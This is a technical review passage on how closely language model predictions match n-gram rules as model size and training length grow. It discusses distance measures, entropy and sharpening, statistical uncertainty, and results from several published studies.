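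The small model differs from the rule by 0.10, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.09, and the large model by 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The measures give the following results.

| Measure | Small model | Large model | Closer to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational distance | 0.20 | 0.15 | Large |
| L-infinity distance | 0.11 | 0.15 | Small |
| KL divergence, rule to model | 0.092 | 0.045 | Large |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.149 | 0.106 | Large |
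| Top-1 agreement | No | Yes | Large |

The larger model is farther from the rule than the small model under L-infinity, but closer under the other four measures. If one compares only the log-probability of the word that occurred, the small model is closer to the rule when that word is "cat", and the large model is closer when it is any other word.

The disagreement comes from two different kinds of error. The small model's probabilities are about as spread out as the rule's but rank the words differently, while the large model's keep the rule's ranking but are more concentrated. Raising each of the rule's probabilities to the power 1.87 and rescaling them to sum to one gives the large model's probabilities. L-infinity measures only the largest single error, so the large model's excess on "cat" puts it farther from the rule than the small model's four moderate errors do.

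### Larger models make sharper predictions

Entropy measures how uncertain, or flat, a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(t) ln p(t).

The entropy of a prediction is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely, so a prediction with lower entropy is sharper. In the example, entropy is 1.33 nats for the rule, 1.31 for the small model and 1.18 for the large one.

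Real models show the same tendency. In *REAL Sampling*, Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) measured the entropy of Pythia models on Wikipedia text and found that average entropy falls as the models get larger, though the size of the change varies by position. When the next token should name a film's screenwriter, a larger model tends to be more certain, but where a text could continue in many ways, models of all sizes are about equally uncertain. At some positions the larger model has higher entropy.

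There is a general reason to expect average entropy to fall as models get larger. A model is fully calibrated if its probabilities match how often tokens occur, so that tokens it gives a 70% chance turn up 70% of the time. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) shows that such a model's average loss equals its average entropy, so a larger calibrated model with a lower loss must make sharper predictions on average. Nguyen's Wikipedia models have losses of 2.63 nats at 160 million parameters and 2.26 at 1.4 billion. If both are calibrated, average uncertainty falls from the equivalent of choosing between about 14 equally likely tokens to choosing between about 10.

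Pythia and several other public model families appear to be reasonably well calibrated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried to correct the probabilities of 45 models and reduced their loss by less than 0.34%. But *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 has an average entropy systematically below its loss, although its loss is similar to that of the other models tested. Qwen3's predictions are therefore more confident than their accuracy justifies. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested Qwen models, but both findings can hold because slight overconfidence lowers entropy in proportion to the excess and raises loss only in proportion to its square. Anyone comparing models should therefore measure entropy directly instead of inferring it from loss.

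A model can appear to switch from short-context rules to long-context ones when its predictions have only become sharper. This is because n-gram rules with longer contexts are sharper, on average over the training text. Suppose a model's prediction starts out identical to the four-word rule above, then sharpens to the large model's probabilities without the model using any additional context. Its variational distance from that rule rises from 0 to 0.15, while its distance from a long-context rule whose context is always followed by "cat" in the training text falls from 0.60 to 0.45.

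Sharpening a prediction in this way affects some measures more than others. It never changes the order of the tokens, so it can't change top-1 agreement with a fixed rule. But it can change Nguyen's top-1 figures, because Nguyen picks the optimal rule by distance and a sharper prediction may be closest to a different rule. Correlation is only partly protected from sharpening. Doubling every log-probability, for example, would leave it unchanged, but the probabilities must still sum to one, which requires a different correction in each context.

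### Separating sharpness from rule-following

The most direct check is to give the models equal entropy before measuring their distance from the rule. One raises all the probabilities in a prediction to the same power and rescales them to sum to 1, choosing the power that gives the desired entropy. Flattening the large model's prediction to the small model's 1.31 nats gives "cat" a probability of 0.425 and each other word about 0.192. The large model's variational and L-infinity distances from the rule are then both 0.025, compared with 0.20 and 0.11 for the small model. The large model is now closer to the rule by both measures, so its higher L-infinity distance before flattening came entirely from its confidence.

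One could instead sharpen the small model until its average entropy equals the large model's. Sharpening adds no information about the text, so if the small model ends up as far from a three-token rule as the large model is, the large model's use of context isn't needed to explain the trend. If the large model is still further from the rule, something other than sharpness must explain the remaining difference.

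A third approach is to compare only positions of similar difficulty, without changing the predictions. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) does this for a related problem, predicting a large model's uncertainty from a small model's internal state. The two models' entropies correlate so strongly that a predictor can do well by just reporting the small model's entropy. To rule out that shortcut, the study trains separate predictors on narrow bands of the small model's entropy, within which the correlation is negligible.

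For comparisons across many model sizes, the entropy bands should come from one fixed reference model, as in Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' work, so that each band contains the same tokens for every model. If each model defined its own bands, larger models would place more tokens in the low-entropy bands, and the comparison would mix changes in predictions with changes in the sample. Their results for Pythia also show that a single average can mislead, because disagreement between separately trained copies shrinks more slowly with model size at difficult positions than at easy ones. Fixed bands hold only the text constant, and a larger model can still make sharper predictions within a band, so the bands work best with one of the other two checks.

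Neither Nguyen nor Michaelov and colleagues match models on entropy. A larger model may be more confident because it uses more context. In the story where Lily's mother refuses the dog, a model that uses the refusal will be more confident that Lily gets a cat, and that confidence is a real departure from any three-token rule. Matching entropy would remove part of this departure along with the confound. A study of scale would therefore need both raw distances, which measure how well a rule reproduces the model's actual predictions, and entropy-matched distances, which measure how much of any change goes beyond a change in confidence.

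## The same rules tested on models of three sizes

Nguyen compared n-gram rules with transformers of 160 million, 420 million and 1.4 billion parameters. By every measure reported, the larger models are further from rules with one or two tokens of context. With seven tokens, the differences are small, and whether the larger models are further from the rules depends on the measure. The distances are not corrected for the larger models' sharper predictions.

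### Six networks and one ruleset

The three network sizes share a design but differ in width and depth. The smallest has 12 layers and represents each token with 896 numbers. The middle one also has 12 layers but uses 1,536 numbers, and the largest has 24 layers and uses 2,048. Nguyen trained six networks, one of each size on TinyStories and one of each size on Wikipedia, each with a single pass over its data. The held-out test text was 100 stories, about 22,000 tokens in total, and ten Wikipedia sequences of 2,048 tokens each.

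Nguyen compared every network with the full ruleset, in which a rule may keep, drop or replace each token, for maximum context lengths from one to seven. The closest rule for the same word can differ between networks. Nguyen does not report results by size for the smaller rulesets or for backoff, which would have been a useful control.

| | TinyStories 160M | TinyStories 420M | TinyStories 1.4B | Wikipedia 160M | Wikipedia 420M | Wikipedia 1.4B |
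|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (nats per token) | 1.43 | 1.28 | 1.22 | 2.63 | 2.43 | 2.26 |
| Accuracy on the text | 63.2% | 65.9% | 66.9% | 50.0% | 52.3% | 54.9% |
| Variational distance, 1 token | 0.692 | 0.711 | 0.718 | 0.737 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Variational distance, 7 tokens | 0.275 | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.397 | 0.391 | 0.388 |
| L-infinity distance, 1 token | 0.482 | 0.511 | 0.522 | 0.429 | 0.455 | 0.480 |
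| L-infinity distance, 7 tokens | 0.141 | 0.153 | 0.157 | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.150 |
| Top-1 agreement, 1 token | 31.4% | 30.7% | 30.5% | 25.9% | 24.7% | 24.3% |
| Top-1 agreement, 7 tokens, rule chosen by variational distance | 77.9% | 77.9% | 78.2% | 63.8% | 64.3% | 65.0% |
| Top-1 agreement, 7 tokens, rule chosen by L-infinity | 79.6% | 79.2% | 79.3% | 67.8% | 67.7% | 67.7% |

The larger networks are clearly better language models. As size increases, the average probability given to the correct next token rises from 0.515 to 0.561 on the stories and from 0.383 to 0.438 on Wikipedia. These figures are 1 minus the average distance Nguyen measured between each prediction and the correct token, treated as a one-hot distribution.

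### Where the order of the sizes reverses

The next table gives the change in distance and agreement from the smallest network to the largest at every context length. A positive change in distance or a negative change in agreement means that the rules fit the largest network worse than the smallest.

| Change from 160M to 1.4B | 1 token | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational distance, TinyStories | +0.026 | +0.029 | +0.026 | +0.019 | +0.012 | +0.005 | −0.001 |
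| Variational distance, Wikipedia | +0.031 | +0.029 | +0.016 | +0.007 | +0.001 | −0.005 | −0.009 |
| L-infinity distance, TinyStories | +0.040 | +0.040 | +0.037 | +0.032 | +0.026 | +0.020 | +0.016 |
| L-infinity distance, Wikipedia | +0.051 | +0.048 | +0.037 | +0.029 | +0.023 | +0.019 | +0.015 |
| Agreement (points), rule by variational distance, TinyStories | −0.9 | −1.2 | −1.4 | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
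| Agreement (points), rule by variational distance, Wikipedia | −1.6 | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.8 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| Agreement (points), rule by L-infinity, TinyStories | −0.9 | −1.3 | −1.5 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Agreement (points), rule by L-infinity, Wikipedia | −1.6 | −1.5 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

On TinyStories, the smallest network is closest to the rules by variational distance, and the largest is furthest away, at every length from one to six tokens. At seven tokens, the smallest network is slightly further away than the other two, at 0.275 compared with 0.274, though with rounding the true difference could be anything from almost zero to 0.002.

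The reversal on Wikipedia is clearer and comes earlier. The original order holds up to four tokens. At five the networks are nearly level (0.445, 0.445 and 0.446), and at six the order reverses (0.418, 0.414 and 0.413). The gap grows to 0.009 at seven tokens. The reversal may come sooner because the networks differ more in quality on Wikipedia, by 0.37 nats of loss against 0.21 on the stories. Another possible reason is that Wikipedia has nine times as many training tokens, so it offers more matches for long rules, but two datasets are too few to separate these explanations.

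Under L-infinity distance, the order of the networks never reverses. The gap between the smallest and largest networks narrows as the context grows, but the distances shrink too. In relative terms, the largest network is 8 to 13% further from the rules than the smallest on TinyStories and 11 to 15% further on Wikipedia. With seven tokens of context, it is 11% further on both, which gives no reason to expect a reversal at eight or nine tokens.

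Whether top-1 agreement rises with model size also depends on the measure used to pick the rules. On Wikipedia with seven tokens, agreement rises from 63.8% for the smallest model to 65.0% for the largest when Nguyen picks the rules by variational distance, but falls slightly, from 67.8% to 67.7%, when he picks them by L-infinity. Using L-infinity raises agreement for all three models, but most for the smallest, by 4.0 percentage points compared with 2.7 for the largest.

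Raising the limit from four tokens to seven improves the approximation more for larger networks. On TinyStories, it lowers the variational distance by 0.123 for the smallest network and 0.143 for the largest. On Wikipedia, the reductions are 0.080 and 0.096. Larger networks may use more of the context, or they may only make sharper predictions, as rules with longer contexts also do. The reversal does not show that larger networks move towards seven-token rules, because the seven-token ruleset includes every shorter rule as well.

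### Mixed results and stable averages

Nguyen calls the results mixed because the effect of size changes direction with the context length and the measure. He adds that how well the rules match the networks varies much less with size than the networks' performance does. This holds for seven tokens of context and variational distance. On Wikipedia, the distance to the actual next token falls by 0.055, while the distance to the best rule falls by only 0.009. On TinyStories, they fall by 0.046 and 0.001. Accuracy rises by 4.9 points on Wikipedia and 3.7 on TinyStories, while top-1 agreement rises by 1.2 and 0.3.

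The contrast is weaker for short rules. The variational distance to one-token rules changes by 0.031 on Wikipedia and 0.026 on TinyStories, more than half as much as the distance to the actual next token. The L-infinity distance to one-token rules changes by 0.051 and 0.040, nearly as much as the distance to the actual next token. Both can be compared with the same next-token distance because the two measures are equal when one of the distributions is one-hot. So only the fit of the largest ruleset is stable, and only under one of the two distances.

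Even that stability is hard to interpret, because greater confidence alone brings a model closer to the one-hot rules, which contain no information about language. The next table shows estimates of each model's distance from those rules, calculated as before by subtracting the model's accuracy from 1.

| | TinyStories 160M | TinyStories 420M | TinyStories 1.4B | Wikipedia 160M | Wikipedia 420M | Wikipedia 1.4B |
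|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best one-hot rule (estimate) | 0.368 | 0.341 | 0.331 | 0.500 | 0.477 | 0.451 |
| Best n-gram rule, 7 tokens | 0.275 | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.397 | 0.391 | 0.388 |
| Lead of the n-gram rules | 0.093 | 0.067 | 0.057 | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.063 |

From the smallest network to the largest, the one-hot rules get closer to the network's predictions by 0.037 on TinyStories and 0.049 on Wikipedia. The n-gram rules get closer by only 0.001 and 0.009, so their lead over the one-hot rules shrinks by about two fifths on both datasets. The estimate depends on the networks' calibration, which Nguyen doesn't report. If the estimate is roughly right, the n-gram rules may fit larger networks better where the next token is nearly certain and worse elsewhere, which would leave the average almost unchanged.

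### Size or quality of training

One pass over TinyStories lasts only about 1,830 training steps, because the dataset has 480 million tokens and Nguyen's networks process 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. His standard schedule gradually raises the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) over the first 1,000 steps. If he kept that schedule here, more than half of the training came before the learning rate peaked. He gave his standard model four passes partly to avoid this problem. One pass over Wikipedia lasts about 16,800 steps, so the same increase would take up only 6% of the training.

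The shortage of text affects the largest network most. On TinyStories it saw about one token for every three parameters, while the smallest saw three tokens per parameter. On Wikipedia the largest saw about 3 tokens per parameter and the smallest about 27. The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, saw about 25. The losses reflect this shortage. Going from 420 million parameters to 1.4 billion lowers the loss on TinyStories by only 0.06 nats, after a drop of 0.15 for the previous step. On Wikipedia the two steps lower the loss by 0.20 and 0.17. Wikipedia is therefore the better test of size, though even there the largest network would probably have benefited from far more training.

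The standard 160-million-parameter model, trained for four passes over TinyStories, predicts the stories better than the largest model in the size test, even though it is no bigger than the smallest.

| TinyStories model | Passes | Loss | Variational distance, 1 token | 3 tokens | 7 tokens | L-infinity, 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 1 | 1.43 | 0.692 | 0.460 | 0.275 | 0.141 |
| 420M | 1 | 1.28 | 0.711 | 0.479 | 0.274 | 0.153 |
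| 1.4B | 1 | 1.22 | 0.718 | 0.486 | 0.274 | 0.157 |
| 160M | 4 | 1.11 | 0.738 | 0.507 | 0.273 | 0.170 |

The model with four passes continues every trend in the table. Training a 160-million-parameter network for three more passes increases its distance from one-token rules by 0.046, compared with only 0.026 from using nearly nine times as many parameters. Across the four models, distance from short rules consistently increases as loss falls, but not as size grows. The two experiments may have used different random draws of 100 stories, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. Still, the simplest reading is that on TinyStories the fit of short rules depends on how well a network predicts the text, and that extra parameters matter because they improve the predictions.

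### How much the differences can bear

Nguyen gives no error bars. The standard error of an agreement rate p measured on n independent tokens is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.33 percentage points for 65.0% on 20,480 Wikipedia tokens. If the smallest and largest networks had been tested on separate samples of that size, the standard error of the difference between their agreement rates would be about 0.47 points. The observed rise of 1.2 points would then be about two and a half standard errors, and the rise of 0.3 points on TinyStories would be less than one.

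Two features of the experiment make this calculation wrong, possibly in opposite directions. The first is that all the networks predict the same tokens, so the comparison is paired. Easy positions are easy for each network, so much of the random variation from the choice of text cancels out of the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons of models for this reason, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which they were several times more powerful than unpaired ones. Let D be the share of positions at which one network agrees with its best rule and the other doesn't. The standard error of the difference is then about √(D/n). If the two networks' agreement with their rules were independent, D would be about 46% and the standard error would be the 0.47 points calculated above. Nguyen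 doesn't report D, but if it were 15%, the standard error would be 0.27 points.

The second feature is that the Wikipedia tokens come from only ten sequences, and neighbouring tokens are far from independent. One of the held-out passages that Nguyen prints is about swallows. It repeats the word "swallow" and the scientific name *Pygochelidon*, which the tokenizer splits into six pieces. A rule that fits such a name once will probably fit it again a few lines later. If tokens in the same sequence have a correlation of ρ and each sequence has m tokens, the standard error grows by a factor of

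√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 2,048 tokens per sequence, a correlation of only 0.004 between tokens in the same sequence triples the standard error. With about 220 tokens per story, the same correlation raises it by less than 40%, so the 100 stories are a much better sample than the ten Wikipedia sequences, despite the similar number of tokens. Tripling is plausible. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for clustered standard errors more than three times the naive ones, which assume independence, though in tests made up of separate questions, not running text.

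Pairing helps here too, because an article that is hard to fit for all the networks doesn't affect the difference between them. The remaining uncertainty comes from how much that difference varies between sequences, which one can measure by computing it for each sequence and treating the ten results as ten observations. For the rise of 1.2 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, the standard deviation of those ten differences would have to be below about 1.7 points. For the fall of 0.009 in variational distance, it would have to be below about 0.013. A cruder check would be to count the sequences in which the largest network is closer to the rules. Nine or ten out of ten would make chance an unlikely explanation, but eight would not be enough. Neither check is possible with Nguyen's averages. Researchers with access to the token-level results could also redraw whole sequences at random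 and recompute the difference each time, just as *A Calibrated Instrument* redraws whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

The rise in distance from short rules is better supported. Distance lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, and the naive standard error of a difference in average distance is at most 0.005 on either dataset, even without pairing. The rises of 0.026 and 0.031 at a context length of one token are at least five times that. They also appear on two unrelated corpora and in all three measures. Agreement between neighbouring context lengths adds less evidence because those figures come from the same networks, the same text and overlapping rulesets.

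None of these calculations accounts for variation between training runs. Nguyen trained one network of each size on each corpus, so a difference between two sizes could partly be a difference between two runs. These differences can be large for individual predictions. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared Pythia models with copies trained from different random starting points and on differently ordered data. At 70 million parameters, the average distance between two copies was greater than the distance between a model and the training-data counts. At the two largest sizes compared, it was smaller. Much of this noise should average out over 20,000 positions, but even a little remaining noise could change differences of 0.001 or 0.005. Nguyen trained five copies of the 160-million-parameter model for another experiment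 and could have used them to estimate the variation between runs.

An earlier version of Nguyen's paper shows how much the results can vary. It describes the same Wikipedia test, also with a 1.4-billion-parameter network, ten held-out sequences and rules chosen by L-infinity. Agreement was 26.1% with one token of context and 41.4% with two, compared with 24.3% and 39.7% in the later version. These differences of 1.8 and 1.7 points are slightly larger than the gaps between the smallest and largest networks. At six tokens, the two versions differ by only 0.2 points. The network's accuracy was 50.1% in the earlier version and 54.9% in the later one, so either the network or the test text must have changed.

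Finally, three model sizes spanning a factor of nine are a narrow range to extrapolate from. The change of 0.009 over that range could continue in larger models or level off at the next size.

### No direct repeat, and a close relative

Nguyen left the effect of model size to future work. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of larger models that uses Nguyen's method of picking the best of many rules for each prediction. Michaelov and colleagues tested larger models, but against fixed n-gram predictors. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) also uses fixed predictors, and reports that the rank correlation between Pythia's probabilities and 5-gram scores from Wikipedia falls from 0.57 at 70 million parameters to 0.44 at 2.8 billion.

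The most similar study at larger scale is Izzo's, which at first seems to contradict Nguyen's result for short rules. It covers Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and measures the variational distance between a model's prediction and the counts of what followed the same string in the training data. Agreement generally improves with size and training. For 20% of the strings tested, the distance is at most 0.0056, which is nearly a perfect match.

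The models get different amounts of context in the two studies. Izzo gives the model only the string whose continuations he has counted, so the model and the counts have exactly the same context. Nguyen's networks receive everything that came earlier in the sequence, while the rules use at most seven tokens. A larger model can therefore reproduce the short-context counts more accurately and still depart from them more often in running text, where it can also use the earlier words. Together, the studies suggest that both happen.

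Izzo's sample also favours large models in ways that Nguyen's does not. The strings come from the training data, because the counts for a full context exist only there, so a model that memorises more will match the counts better. Izzo sampled evenly across bands of length and frequency, which makes repeated templates and program code far more common than in ordinary text. Sharper predictions probably help the larger model too, because the counts are sharper than either model's predictions. On the same strings, the average entropy is 3.14 nats for the 410-million-parameter model's predictions, 2.75 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model's, and 1.59 for the counts.

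The trend with size isn't perfectly regular either. The 12-billion-parameter model fits worse on average than the trend would suggest, but only for single-token strings. Izzo warns that Pythia's developers set the starting parameters of the two largest models incorrectly, so these may have trained less well than they should have.

Repeating Nguyen's test on the Pythia models now looks at least partly feasible. Izzo looked up his counts in infini-gram, Liu and colleagues' sorted index of a corpus. The same index works for any rule that only keeps or drops tokens, because the remaining tokens form an unbroken phrase to search for. These rules make up 128 of the 610 with up to seven tokens of context. The wildcard rules are harder because a sorted list of phrases doesn't directly support a search with gaps in the middle.

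## N-gram resemblance across model families and training

Comparing a language model with one fixed n-gram predictor takes far less work than searching hundreds of rules at every position, so researchers have done it for models of up to 12 billion parameters. It also avoids choosing a rule after seeing the model's prediction. In these comparisons, larger models clearly end up further from short n-grams, but two studies of the same model family seem to disagree about 5-grams.

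### The models and the test words

Michaelov and colleagues compared n-gram predictors with 1,418 model instances, each a network at one point in its training. To check whether the results hold only for transformers, they also trained small models of two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. These carry a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier token.

| Family | Design | Sizes | Training runs per size | Training text | Tokens by the end |
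|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Transformer | Ten, 14M to 12B | 10 up to 410M, 1 above that | The Pile | About 300 billion |
| Open-GPT2 | Transformer | 117M and 345M | 4 | OpenWebText | About 200 billion |
| Parc-Pythia | Transformer | 160M | 6 | OpenWebText | About 2 billion |
| Parc-Mamba | Mamba | 130M | 6 | OpenWebText | About 2 billion |
| Parc-RWKV | RWKV | 169M | 6 | OpenWebText | About 2 billion |

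The evidence about size is limited because only five of the networks have a billion parameters or more. Each of the five has one training run, and together they account for about 100 of the 1,418 instances.

Each of the roughly 78,000 test words comes from a different web sentence that appears in neither training corpus. Every test word is at least the fifth word in its sentence, so a 5-gram predictor always has four words of context. Michaelov and colleagues counted n-grams in each model's training corpus. They counted words instead of tokens because the model families split text into tokens differently.

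The test gives the model only the part of the sentence before the test word. In the story about Lily, for instance, it leaves out the mother's refusal of the dog. In running text, a larger model could use the earlier sentences to make predictions that differ more from those of a short n-gram, so the test may understate the effect of size.

### Each n-gram length peaks in turn

At every checkpoint, Michaelov and colleagues correlated each model's log-probabilities for the test words with those of n-gram predictors, from unigram to 5-gram. In all the models, the correlation with unigrams peaks first, and the peaks for longer n-grams follow in order. At the first peak, a model gives "slept" much the same probability in any context, based on how common the word is. Later its prediction depends on whether the previous word was "dog", and later still on whether the previous two were "tired dog".

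Michaelov and colleagues report that Chang, Tu and Bergen had already found this order in 2024, in five training runs of a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei had reported something similar for older recurrent networks in 2016. Michaelov and colleagues also found that the correlation with shorter n-grams falls as the correlation with longer ones rises, which the order alone does not show.

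The fall is greater in larger models. By the end of training, small models correlate with the longer n-grams about as well as large models do, or almost as well, but they still correlate more strongly than large models with the short ones. Michaelov and colleagues base their suggestion about the limited capacity of small models on this pattern.

Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain these patterns, at least for the smaller models. The curves for different runs of the same model almost coincide. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities that any two of the 18 Parc models give to single words have a correlation of at least 0.93 at the same step, even if one model is a transformer and the other isn't. This is also reassuring for Nguyen's comparison, which had one run per size, although it doesn't rule out small differences in distance.

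### Word frequency, 5-grams and meaning

To separate these overlapping correlations, Michaelov and colleagues used their regression of the model's log-probability on word frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity of meaning to the context. All variables are on a common scale, and each weight gives the change in log-probability when its predictor changes and the other two stay fixed.

The weights go through three phases in every model family:

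- In the first phase, the weight on word frequency climbs from about zero to its peak. The weight on similarity rises as well, while the weight on 5-grams dips slightly below zero.
- In the second, the frequency weight falls and the 5-gram weight rises sharply.
- In the third, both change more slowly and begin to settle.

The three predictors explain the most variance in a model's log-probabilities, between 86% and 98% depending on the model, when the frequency weight peaks very early in training. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) puts the bigram and trigram peaks of the Pythia models at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and the frequency peak comes before those. The 98% figure therefore comes from a network that has completed less than 1% of its training and has learned little besides which words are common.

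The fit then drops steeply. It levels off in models with fewer than about 500 million parameters and drops furthest in the largest ones, but it never goes below 50%. The predictors explain less than half the variance only at the earliest checkpoints, up to step 128 for the 14-million-parameter model, step 64 for the 31-million-parameter model and step 32 for the rest.

Michaelov and colleagues interpret the larger drop as a sign that large models respond to more complex cues, since these models already do better on standard benchmarks at that stage. That is plausible, but part of the drop could have another cause. Michaelov and Levy cite Oh and Schuler's finding that more powerful models give rare words relatively higher probabilities. If this narrows the spread of log-probabilities, the regression would explain a smaller share of that spread even if its errors stayed the same size.

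The weights are better evidence on this point. Late in training, the weight on word frequency is higher in small models and the weight on 5-grams is higher in large ones. A narrower spread alone would lower both weights, so it can't explain why they change in opposite directions as models get larger.

Word frequency keeps a positive weight even in the largest models. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that these models still give common words too much probability relative to the 5-gram counts. But those counts are poor evidence when the four-word context is rare. A good predictor would combine them with counts from shorter contexts, so one would expect it to give some extra weight to frequency.

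The results also barely change if the n-gram counts come from a corpus the model wasn't trained on, for example if OpenWebText counts are used to predict a model trained on the Pile. The regression therefore seems to pick up regularities found in any large collection of English. It gives little evidence that a model reproduces the particular counts in its own training text, which Nguyen's and Izzo's comparisons test more directly.

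### Do larger models follow 5-grams more or less?

Larger Pythia models' predictions seem to resemble 5-gram predictions less closely. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, by Jacobs and Grobol, the rank correlation falls from 0.57 at 70 million parameters to 0.44 at 2.8 billion. This is the opposite of what one might expect if the 5-gram weight is higher in larger models. The 70-million-parameter model had the highest correlation, above that of the smaller 14-million-parameter model.

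One reason the two findings can both be true is that a regression weight is different from a correlation. Leave out similarity for simplicity, and let r₁ be the model's correlation with word frequency, r₅ its correlation with 5-gram scores, and r₁₅ the correlation between those two predictors. On the common scale, the 5-gram weight is

b₅ = (r₅ − r₁ × r₁₅) / (1 − r₁₅²).

The subtraction removes the part of the 5-gram correlation that word frequency could account for. If a larger model depends much less on word frequency, the subtraction is smaller, and the weight can rise while the correlation falls. The following invented numbers show this for r₁₅ = 0.60.

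| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with word frequency | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Correlation with 5-gram scores | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Weight on word frequency | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Weight on 5-gram scores | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Variance explained | 80% | 64% |

The large model has a lower correlation with 5-gram scores but a higher 5-gram weight. The variance explained also falls, as it does in the real models. In general, the 5-gram weight rises whenever r₅ falls by less than r₁₅ times the fall in r₁.

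This can't be the whole explanation, because Michaelov and colleagues also calculated plain correlations. In their data, large models correlate with the longer n-grams at least about as well as small ones do, whereas Jacobs and Grobol found a drop of 0.13. Word frequency and 5-gram scores have a correlation of 0.445 in Jacobs and Grobol's data. By the arithmetic above, a drop of 0.13 means that the 5-gram weight would rise only if the correlation with word frequency fell by more than 0.29 between the two model sizes. They report an overall correlation of 0.187 between model probabilities and word frequency, so a fall that large is possible only if the small model is well above that figure and the large one is near zero.

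The two studies also used different test words, which I think is the more likely source of the remaining disagreement.

Jacobs and Grobol used 3,085 sentence beginnings that psychologists had written for experiments. At least 100 people had supplied a next word for each. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people answered "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". A 5-gram predictor uses at most the last four words, "and feared encountering a", so it can't use "bees", the word that matters most. The five most probable continuations in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model include "new", which fits the last few words but has nothing to do with bees. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, "new" is no longer among the top five.

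A 5-gram fails on sentences like this, and a model does better by using the whole context. Michaelov and colleagues' test words come from ordinary sentences, where the last four words are often enough to predict the next one, so a larger model gains less by departing from the 5-gram.

The source of the counts may matter too. Jacobs and Grobol took theirs from Wikipedia, which is far smaller than the Pile and written in a different style from their test sentences. If a four-word context never precedes a given answer in Wikipedia, the predictor backs off to a shorter context. Many of the "5-gram" scores may therefore be bigram or unigram scores, and in both studies, larger models follow short-context n-grams less closely. However, Michaelov and colleagues saw little change when they replaced the Pile with OpenWebText.

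Scoring Jacobs and Grobol's sentences with counts from the Pile would show how much the corpus contributes, and fitting the same regression to those sentences would show whether the 5-gram weight still rises with model size. Until someone does this, the safest conclusion is that larger models depend less on word frequency and very short contexts, and that whether they resemble 5-grams more or less than smaller models do depends on the text and the measure.

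Jacobs and Grobol also compared models trained on the Pile with models trained on a version without duplicate documents. Removing duplicates lowered the models' correlation with 5-gram scores, but less so in larger models. They conclude that small models are more prone to memorise n-grams from repeated text. Some of the resemblance between small models and n-grams may therefore come from repetition in the training data.

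### How the resemblance changes during training

The successive peaks show that training length matters as well as size. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) had tested the idea that neural networks learn simple statistics of their data before complex ones. One of its measures was the KL divergence between the predictions of Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and those of unigram and bigram models. According to Michaelov and colleagues, this divergence follows a similar pattern to their correlations, with predictions moving away from these short n-grams as training continues, and further in larger models. This agreement is useful because KL divergence compares whole distributions, while the correlations use only the word that occurred.

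In a separate test, Belrose and colleagues used unigram and bigram models to generate sequences of 2,049 tokens and measured Pythia's loss on this artificial text. The loss reaches a low point between training steps 64 and 256, rises until about step 1,000, and then falls again. In the 12-billion-parameter model, early checkpoints have about the same loss throughout a sequence, but from around step 8,000 the loss on bigram text decreases from the beginning of a sequence to the end. The model apparently uses the earlier tokens to identify the kind of text and adapts its predictions. The second fall therefore doesn't mean that the models return to n-gram predictions on ordinary text.

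In smaller models, the loss on the artificial text starts to rise again late in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that all models learn n-gram statistics early, and that larger ones have enough capacity to keep them while learning more sophisticated features. If so, a large model's predictions on ordinary text may differ from those of short n-grams because the model has better information, even though it can still use n-grams. Michaelov and colleagues similarly cite studies in which larger models continue to predict common phrases, sometimes more strongly than small models, even where a different continuation would fit the context better.

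Nguyen tracked a 160-million-parameter model over four passes through TinyStories, comparing its predictions at each position with the closest rule from the full ruleset. The distance to rules with four or fewer tokens of context first fell and eventually rose. With five tokens it levelled off, and with six or seven it was still falling when training ended. This pattern looks much like the successive peaks in Michaelov and colleagues' data, although the method, text and measure all differ.

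As in the comparison of three model sizes, growing confidence alone could explain some of the movement from short rules to long ones. It is harder to explain another of Nguyen's results that way: even while the model moves away from the short rules, the rule closest to it becomes a better predictor of the actual story. Sharpening a prediction doesn't change its top token, so if only confidence changed, there would be little reason to expect this improvement. The model's preferences among tokens must also be improving.

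Training for too long can also move a model away from short n-gram rules without improving its predictions. Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on TinyStories for ten passes, until it overfitted, and measured its loss when it could see only the last one to seven tokens. With two or more tokens, this loss eventually rises on both the training stories and the held-out ones. Nguyen interprets this as the model using its capacity to memorise long passages and getting worse at using short contexts. A growing distance from short n-gram rules is therefore a sign of better prediction only if the loss on new text is still falling.

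### Separating size from training length

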